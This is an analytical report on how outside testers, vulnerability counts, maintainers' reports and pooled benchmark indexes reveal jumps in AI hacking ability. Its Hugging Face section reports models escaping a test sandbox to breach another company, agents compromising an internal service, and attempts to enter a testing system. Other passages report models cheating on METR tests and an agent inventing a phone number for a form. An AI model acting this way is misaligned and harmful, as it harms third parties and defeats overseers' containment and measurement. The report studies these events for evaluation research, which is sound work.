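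Irregular's older suite of 22 short tasks was saturated and would have revealed little. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every task at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 20, so by that count the new model was slightly worse.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI also keeps its tasks secret, but it sells nothing. It is part of a government department, so a worrying result can reach officials without waiting for a developer to publish it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, while Irregular says it keeps its tasks secret to avoid contamination.

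AISI's The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Because AISI counts the steps completed, it could see models getting closer to finishing the attack before any of them did.

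This is probably the best case so far of a secret test publicly showing a jump before public benchmarks could. AISI had published results by April 15, when the ministers' letter cited them. The newer public benchmarks that clearly showed the gap were available by June 11, when Epoch AI published its analysis, so AISI was ahead of them by at most eight weeks. But Anthropic had already given its own warning, which AISI's result independently confirmed.

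The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Britain's AI minister said that nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in the first round of testing.

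Early access to GPT-6.2 Astra could have given officials AISI's test results about four days before the launch, while the public got them two weeks after it. Constantin reports that AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the system card on November 17, and AISI published its results on December 1. For both groups, the results came after the jump itself, since GPT-6 Astra could already solve the range and OpenAI had rated that model "Critical" at the start of September.

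Time and cost can still show improvement on Zero Energy after the solve rate no longer can. GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An institute that records these figures can keep comparing models after they all reach a 100% solve rate.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out some important limits to the result. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The range had automated defences but no security team watching. AISI plans to run future tests both from outside the network and from a foothold, which should show whether the models can also break in.

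Irregular and AISI describe GPT-6 Astra's limits differently. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI considers its own test results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, which a model can receive for planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target by itself. The two may mean different things by "hardened". A well-run company network with one configuration mistake is an easier target than the best-defended phone. A minister who received only one of the reports could get a different impression of the danger from one who received only the other.

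### The two versions of Mythos Preview

An early tester may test the wrong version of a model. Some outsiders tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but the version Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners on April 7 was stronger. AISI based its first results on an earlier checkpoint and received a newer one only after publishing them.

| AISI range | Early Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Later Mythos Preview |
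| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | Not solved | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower is a range modelled on industrial control systems. The early Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

Anthropic and OpenAI looked nearly level when judged by the early version of Mythos, and GPT-5.5 did better on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reasonably concluded that defenders were losing their head start much sooner than the 6 to 18 months Anthropic had expected rivals to need to catch up. The gap looked considerably larger after AISI and others tested the later version.

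AISI's result on The Last Ones couldn't have settled this by itself, because the difference between solving it in 3 of 10 runs and in 6 of 10 is about 1.4 standard errors and could be luck. The Cooling Tower result and the new public benchmarks made the case much stronger.

The mix-up probably also affected the British government's warning. The ministers' letter came out eight days after the partners got the stronger model, but AISI's published results were for the weaker one. The letter's advice on basic security was sensible either way. If the ministers had been deciding whether to restrict the model, they could have underestimated it. AISI now notes that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of the frontier as much as a new release can. A report on an unreleased model should therefore identify the exact version, and someone should repeat at least part of the test on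 the version customers get.

### Days of access, shared connections and expensive tasks

Repeating tests takes time that testers often don't have. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Axios reported that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks. Some testing windows were already short in 2025, when Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers give access voluntarily, so testers can't insist on more time.

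Testers also often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, so ten attempts can use a billion. If the shared connection allowed 100,000 tokens a minute, they would take a week. A tester with four days would have to make fewer attempts or lower the token limit for each, and either change would make the tester more likely to miss a jump in capability.

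Long runs leave testers little time to recover from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who discovered a fault in Zero Energy on the third day of a four-day window couldn't count on finishing another run.

More access wouldn't solve every problem, because models increasingly cheat on tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, got three very different answers for GPT-5.6 Sol:

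| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

At METR's usual pace of a doubling about every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are about a year and a half of progress apart. The same test data could therefore support raising an alarm or not, and METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so the results were hardly usable as a warning. METR's report is dated June 26, 13 days before OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so the public seems to have heard from an outside tester before OpenAI published its full safety document.

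Good tasks are also expensive. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy them on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a set of 40 tasks, the same number as in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. Each task would also lose much of its value as soon as someone disclosed the vulnerability.

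One AI company told Canal that he could let its model search for new flaws on the open internet instead. FrontierCyber is a controlled version of that idea, in which models look for unknown flaws in equipment that Irregular hosts. Irregular therefore doesn't need to buy flaws, but it does need racks of phones, systems for resetting them, and experts to check unusual solutions. Failures are also harder to interpret than in tests with purchased vulnerabilities, because a fully updated phone may not have a flaw that the model could exploit.

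### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, thinks outside testing should start earlier. He argued on X that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart model with bad aims could already do damage during training or the developer's own tests. Axios reported his remark a week after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

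Hobbhahn is mainly concerned with preventing harm, but his argument also implies that warnings need to come earlier. If a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, a warning four days before release may come weeks too late. Testing during training would also let outsiders measure a model's capability several times instead of once. With such tests, they might have noticed how quickly Mythos Preview was improving between versions.

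Testing a model before it is ready for release can produce a public warning. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. This warning also came before AISI's Zero Energy results. But as the developer, OpenAI already had the model and didn't need anyone's permission to test it or discuss the results publicly.

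The main difficulty for outside testers is that an unfinished model is usually weaker than the final one. A reassuring score halfway through training can mislead, as the early Mythos Preview results did, so a single early test is weak evidence about the final model. Testing every few weeks would help, but outside firms already struggle to get enough time and computing power for one finished model. The developer would also have to give outsiders access to its most valuable secret for months instead of days.

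More testing can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and each extra test of a model without safeguards could lead to a similar breach. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring would help, but that it is hard to build a sandbox that can contain something much smarter than its builders.

It would be cheaper for developers to keep running their own light tests during training and call in outside testers for a full evaluation only when a score breaks from its trend. If the light tests were to include a tester's secret tasks, the tester could share a few with the developer, treat those as no longer secret, and keep the rest for the full evaluation.

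## Evidence from real use: vulnerability counts, incidents and open-ended trials

Outside testers try a model for days or weeks on tasks they built themselves. Companies that run it on their own software learn what it can find in code that attackers might target. The best case for checking whether such use reveals a jump in capability is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026. The project resembles a natural experiment because some organisations got the model and others did not, but Anthropic chose the partners, and the partners changed other things at the same time.

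### More flaws found, and more money spent

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded as CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

More spending on searches could also raise the count. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on searches and finds ten serious flaws. If it raises the budget to $36,000 and each flaw costs the same to find, it will find 36 flaws with the same model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage credits, and an OpenAI programme called Daybreak added more. Nobody has published what the 21 organisations spent, so the count can't show how much better Mythos Preview is on a fixed budget. Counts from later months won't settle this either, because the search effort kept growing. Anthropic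 added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and a $35 million fund for open-source security in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

Curl, a data-transfer tool with over twenty billion installations, offers a rough comparison with the 21 organisations. In late April, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), predicted a record year of perhaps 50 published vulnerabilities in *High-Quality Chaos*. Two days later, he wrote in his weekly letter that, as far as he could tell, nobody had used Mythos Preview on curl. At least some of the rise at the 21 organisations would therefore probably have happened without Mythos.

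CVE counts also arrive late. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch is ready, which is why Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes disclosed vulnerabilities as a lagging indicator. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects by May 22. The maintainers had patched 75 of these and published advisories for 65, so a count of advisories would have included about one in eight. Epoch AI published its count on June 11, eight weeks after AISI's tests had publicly shown the jump.

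The result also depends on what counts as one flaw. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude, and suggests that many of the 271 were minor. But daily.dev's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of a later Mozilla post, reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. If so, minor bugs can't be the main explanation for the gap. Mozilla may have grouped many bugs under one CVE. Either way, an analyst could record the same search as 271 finds or as three.

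Severity ratings need checking too. In Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

### What the Glasswing partners reported

Mozilla's count of 271 is about twelve times the 22 security bugs fixed after its earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, but it's impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the model. The two searches covered different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla had been developing its search software since it started with Opus 4.6. On the Linux news site LWN, one reader objected that a proper experiment would run both models on the same code under the same conditions. malmedal (2026), in *another positive from the blog*, replied that Firefox's developers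 weren't doing academic research and that the result was still useful to decision-makers. Both points seem right, and a twelvefold rise is too large to ignore even without a controlled comparison.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, made a better comparison by running Mythos Preview and other frontier models through the same harness on its own code. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They tended to stop after describing a bug, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack and write a program to prove the attack worked. Cloudflare didn't publish how many bugs each model found, so the size of the difference is unknown.

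Cloudflare's account also shows how much the harness matters. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. Its harness therefore runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code. A separate agent then tries to disprove every finding. If a company built such a harness in the same month it got a new model, both would increase the number of flaws it found.

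The other two accounts are harder to use as evidence about one model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs using Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the reported flaws were false positives at first, but the rate fell as the company provided more information about the software being searched. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said without giving numbers that Mythos Preview was more productive than earlier models and found further improvements in code already under continuous AI review.

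All four had free credits from Anthropic, so they weren't neutral. An anonymous researcher with early access was more reserved in a Reuters article that Insurance Journal ran as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The researcher said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt. That is an improvement because it lets less skilled people do the work, but it would hardly show up in a test run by experts who write good prompts for every model.

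### Curl and AISLE

By contrast, Mythos found little in curl. An outsider with access to it scanned the project, and on May 6 Stenberg's team received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around Mythos was primarily marketing. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that those tools had run first, when the easier bugs were still there.

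Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but later finds make it at least as likely that the scan missed flaws the model could have caught. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a subsequent release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, which people had found in a community effort after the scan. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release was due to fix 22 more, including a rather significant one. Some of these flaws must have been in the code that Mythos scanned. If Cloudflare is right about how little a single session covers, one scan of 178,000 lines may have missed them, and a longer search with the same model might have done much better.

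AISLE, a startup whose AI system looks for flaws in open-source software, tested whether finding such flaws requires a model like Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was much harder. One model worked out the whole problem and another part of it.

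*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes the main objection, which is that the models were told where to look and given hints. Finding the right function among hundreds of thousands of files is a large part of the work, and Fort says the tests didn't cover it.

A bigger problem is that a model could have passed the original FreeBSD test by calling nearly everything vulnerable. A reader noticed that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired code. In a follow-up test two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. They detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, a detection rate of 100%, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, a false alarm rate of 67%. Only one model was right every time.

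In a comment under the same essay, Fort replied that these small experiments shouldn't be confused with AISLE's real system. That system's record is stronger evidence than the experiments. Since mid-2025 it has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI could therefore clearly find vulnerabilities well before Mythos Preview, at least when used by a company that had spent a year building a system for it.

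### Did open-source maintainers notice a change first?

Anyone can send bug reports to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In 2025 many of these volunteers complained about "slop", AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Several maintainers say this changed in early 2026.

Willy Tarreau, a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel, gives the clearest account. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and around ten a week over the past year, but that the increase was all slop. From the beginning of 2026, it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau made these remarks in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. In a social media thread the same month (hanno, 2026), a security researcher raised the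 subject. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, answered "It is real", and Stenberg agreed.

At curl, Stenberg dates the change to March, when the project resumed taking reports through HackerOne. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before AI reports became common. Curl had stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, which may have discouraged junk reports but can't explain the increase in good ones. When asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, under the name bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". In an informal poll, maintainers of 27 other projects reported the same trend.

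These accounts came after test results that showed rapid progress. The kernel maintainers spoke before the Mythos announcement, and Stenberg published curl's figures about two weeks after it:

| Date | Signal |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | OpenAI's capture-the-flag score reportedly reaches 76%, from 27% in August |
| February 2026 | AISI's estimate of the doubling time falls to 4.7 months |
| March | Kernel maintainers publicly describe accurate AI reports |
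| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| April 22 | Stenberg publishes curl's figures |

AISI describes the progress it measured up to February as rapid, so by March anyone following the test results had reason to expect better bug reports. The maintainers added evidence that the gains carried over to real software, which a capture-the-flag task can't provide. They were probably seeing the effects of models older than Mythos Preview, because the change on the kernel list had begun in January. However, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview on open-source code that spring and may have sent some of the reports.

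Tarreau's warning in March described a change that had started about three months earlier. If the kernel team had published a weekly count of correct reports, outsiders might have noticed the change around the time of AISI's February estimate.

Such a count would still need careful interpretation. Every day, Tarreau saw bugs that two different people had each reported, which had never happened before, so the number of reports rose faster than the number of bugs. He also suspected that people were clearing a long backlog of old bugs. rgmoore (2026) found this plausible in *Significant raise of reports*. If so, the number of reports will eventually fall even if models keep improving.

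### Open-world evaluations

Maintainers see results without knowing which model produced them or how much anyone spent. Open-world evaluations record both. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for tests in which an agent works on one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and researchers read its logs closely instead of relying on a score. Kapoor and colleagues don't count Anthropic's search for flaws in Firefox as an open-world evaluation, because its main purpose was to fix the browser.

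Their project, CRUX, began with the iPhone app mentioned earlier. They gave the agent a virtual Mac, email and developer accounts, and told it to build a simple app and get it published. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The agent needed help five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these. The only avoidable case came when the agent couldn't find login details it had been given earlier. Once prompted, it solved the problem itself.

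The whole trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The researchers gave Apple four weeks' notice because they were worried about floods of automated submissions. The $25 figure matters more for that risk, since a spammer could check far less often.

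The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which a pass-or-fail score would have missed. Apple still approved the app, even though its sound switch did nothing.

The method has serious limits as a way to detect jumps. A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first try. Kapoor and colleagues say that such trials can't cleanly rank models, because luck may affect the results more than differences between the models do. They ran only Claude Opus 4.6, so the trial can't show whether the ability was new. Running an older model on the same task would have helped show this.

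The trial is also difficult to repeat later, because Apple may change its process and a future agent may find descriptions of the first attempt online. Expert reviewers have to read logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and may miss things. The trials that the paper surveys cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, so few groups could run them on every new model.

These trials are most useful when benchmarks have saturated or when nobody has written a test for the task. Nobody had written a test for publishing an app, and the trial gave Apple a specific warning it could act on. A rise of a few points on a coding benchmark wouldn't have shown which of Apple's processes needed protection.

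### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents are usually a late signal of capability. In May 2026, according to Reuters, Google announced what it called the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown software flaw. By then, AISLE had been using AI to find such flaws for most of a year.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was unusual because no person had ordered it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it didn't plan to release. While trying to solve the test tasks, the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident on July 21.

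A day later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to do this should have surprised nobody. Frontier models had already shown on ExploitBench and ExploitGym that they could write working attacks on real software. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown flaws in real products in Irregular's tests. Both models had also scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's own index of hacking benchmarks.

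The argument is convincing about ability, though Epoch AI made it afterwards and doesn't cite a dated forecast of such an attack. The research model did much of the work, and outsiders had no published scores for it. This weakens the argument only slightly, since weaker models had already shown most of the necessary skills, but it means nobody could have learned from public tests how capable OpenAI's best model was in July.

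For an accident like this one to happen, a model must be able to break in, try to do so without being asked, and get past the controls meant to contain it. The tests that Epoch AI lists mainly measure ability, which isn't enough to predict whether a model will attack unasked. In most of them, the tester tells the model to attack.

Rare behaviour is also hard to catch in a small test. If a model tries to break out in one of every 1,000 runs, a tester who does ten runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A developer that does 10,000 runs in training and testing will almost certainly see it, possibly as a real incident.

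Some evidence about behaviour was public. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests so often that its ability was hard to measure. The break-in was also an attempt to cheat on a test. Epoch AI mentions a case in which AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing system. An attentive reader could have expected more attempts of this kind, but would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company.

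OpenAI had better evidence than anyone outside the company. In late May one of its teams saw agents getting internet access that they weren't supposed to have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity during a hacking test, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI shut down an internal service that agents had compromised. It resumed the hacking tests on July 7, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The first came about six weeks before the break-in, and the signals were in monitoring records that outside testers wouldn't normally see.

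## Combining many private results into one signal

Epoch AI drew on several organisations' tests when it argued that the Hugging Face break-in should have surprised nobody. A government that wants to reach such a judgement before an incident must combine many scores into one estimate, and a simple average gives wrong answers.

### Why averages mislead

Testers score repeated attempts differently. AISI's capture-the-flag scores are the share of single attempts that succeed. Anthropic's SCONE-bench, in which models steal simulated funds from flawed blockchain programs, counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts works. For OpenAI's cyber ranges, one success in 16 attempts is enough. A model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt would score 20% under the first rule, 83% under the second and 97% under the third.

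Tests also have different ceilings. The ExploitGym benchmark requires models to write working exploits for 898 known vulnerabilities. Its paper, *ExploitGym*, estimates that only 60% to 70% of these can be exploited in the default setting, so a perfect model would score about 65%. Scaffolds differ too, since ExploitGym runs each model in the one that the model's developer recommends, while ExploitBench uses the same one for all models.

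Differences in difficulty distort rankings most when some results are missing. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products tested against six kinds of attack, with a third of the combinations left out. The ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order. A product that had mostly faced sophisticated attacks fell from second place to fifth, and one that had faced an easier mix rose from third to first. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together, recovered the true order.

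This was close to a best case for the method, because Kang generated the data from the same kind of curve that the method then fitted. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing.

### The formula, with a worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues, gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α:

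score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch curve from earlier with a slope added, applied to a whole test instead of a single task. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on the first and about 13 on the second. The ability scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

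This invented example is small enough to work through with a calculator. Ash and Birch are older models that set the scale, Cedar is a new model, and Elm has been tested only on the public benchmark.

| Model | Public benchmark | Private suite | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 20% | 10% | 130 (fixed) |
| Birch | 80% | 50% | 150 (fixed) |
| Cedar | 95% | 80% | 162.5 |
| Elm | 90% | Not tested | 155.8 |

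The calculation uses log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because they rise in a straight line with ability.

1. On the public benchmark, the log odds are −1.39 for Ash and +1.39 for Birch. They rise by 2.77 over 20 points of ability, so the slope is 0.139. The 50% mark lies halfway between the two models, so the difficulty is 140.
2. On the private suite, the log odds go from −2.20 to 0, which gives a slope of 0.110. Birch scores exactly 50%, so the difficulty is 150.
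3. Cedar's 95% on the public benchmark has log odds of 2.94. Dividing by the slope puts Cedar 21.2 points above the difficulty, at 161.2. Its 80% on the private suite puts it at 162.6.
4. The ability that best fits both scores, by least squares, is 162.5.

The result is much closer to the private suite's estimate because Cedar has nearly maxed out the public benchmark. One more percentage point there would raise the estimate by about 1.5 points of ability, compared with about 0.6 on the private suite, so the same amount of luck distorts the public benchmark's estimate more. The private suite's secrecy doesn't affect the weighting, and if the public benchmark were the harder one, the result would be closer to its estimate instead.

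By average score, Elm (90%) beats Cedar (87.5%), only because nobody gave Elm the harder test. The index puts Cedar almost seven points ahead.

If Birch was the best model six months ago and the frontier had been rising by one point a month, the trend predicts 156 today, and Cedar is 6.5 months ahead of the trend.

The real index estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitting it took a few seconds. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would locate a model's ability to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4 points.

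The formula's main simplification is that it describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. A pool with many coding tests will therefore overrate Claude models, and the estimate's error bars may not reflect this bias.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

For its cyber index of June 11, 2026, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models construct exploits. It first had to make the scores comparable:

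- On ExploitGym it treated 65% as the maximum. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits therefore became a score of 27% instead of 17%, and GPT-5.5's 120 became 21% instead of 13%. Any ceiling of 50% or more would have led to similar results.
- On CyberGym, where models must trigger a known flaw, it set the maximum at 95% because about one description in twenty was too vague. It suspected that this correction was too small and that the benchmark was essentially saturated.
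- XBOW had published odds, so Epoch AI turned them back into success rates by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. Nine hits per miss becomes 90%. Epoch AI read the odds off a chart and couldn't confirm any further details with XBOW.

Epoch AI then compared the resulting abilities with a straight trend line that starts in early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

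Both intervals lie entirely above zero, which is fairly strong evidence that both models were ahead of trend. The intervals are less useful for a precise alarm. Mythos Preview would have set off an alarm with a threshold of six months ahead of trend, but the chance that it really was that far ahead was only somewhat better than even.

Six weeks later, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. Because models from two developers were now well above it, a fluke in one model's results became a less likely explanation.

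The cyber index has since grown to include 34 cyber benchmarks that the general index lacks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the current version can show a one-off jump in hacking skill but not whether that skill is growing faster than others over the long run, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace.

### The tests behind the jump

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from big gains on four tests:

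| Test | Built by | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd | Public |
| ExploitGym | UC Berkeley and three other research institutions | Public |
| Cyber ranges | AISI | Secret |
| SCONE-bench | Anthropic, with research fellows | Public |

The only secret tests on this list belong to a government institute. XBOW's suite and Irregular's CyScenarioBench were among the inputs, but Epoch AI doesn't name either as a main source of the jump. XBOW's suite is very unlikely to have been one, because the best models found about 90% of its vulnerabilities, the same weakness as the public benchmark in the invented example.

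ExploitBench shows the clearest jump. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its choice. No other model managed this even once in the standard scaffold, though one did so twice in a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller, at about 2.4 standard errors.

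The SCONE-bench result is the weakest of the four. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100%, based on a statement that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. But the updated version that Cheng and colleagues used had only 12 vulnerabilities, all reported in 2026. The index therefore seems to have combined a score on 12 new tasks with other models' scores on the older set. A model that solves 78% of such tasks would get all 12 right about one time in 20. The three other tests still point to a jump, but this score may have made the jump look larger.

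### Different tests, different answers

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from early May, reached a very different answer to nearly the same question a month before Epoch AI. It pooled AISI's and Microsoft's tests with CyberGym and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend, behind GPT-5.5 at 1.36 months. Some of the scores came from the weaker early version of the model, and the analysis didn't include the new exploit benchmarks.

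The pooling method may also have contributed. The analysis estimated the months ahead separately for each test and took the median. A median protects against a single outlier, but if most tests are too easy to show a jump, it also discards the few that can.

Estimates of general capability varied just as much:

| Estimate for Mythos Preview | Skill | Months ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's private index, April | General | 5 to 7 |
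| *How good is Mythos?*, Epoch AI's tests | General | About 1 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, adjusted set of tests | General | About 2 |
| *How good is Mythos?*, pooled cyber tests | Hacking | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI, June | Hacking | 7 |

Anthropic's index uses the same type of formula but hundreds of tests, most of them internal. *How good is Mythos?* estimates the 5 to 7 months from Anthropic's chart, where the trend covers only Anthropic's own models. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of tests. It also had few tests hard enough for the new model, which widened the error bars.

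Anthropic recalculated the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Anyone who wants to raise alarms from a combined index should run the same check.

The private index was also early, because Anthropic published the result with the model. Epoch AI's cyber index appeared 65 days after the announcement, long after Anthropic and AISI had given their warnings, so it gave no one advance warning of the jump. It did largely settle the dispute over whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good.

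Most of the delay had little to do with statistics. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when Mythos Preview came out. Results from the new, harder ones were public by May 22, 45 days after the announcement. The remaining 20 days of the delay went into collecting, correcting and writing up scores. The May 22 date also reduces AISI's lead over the public benchmarks to about five weeks, from the earlier figure of at most eight.

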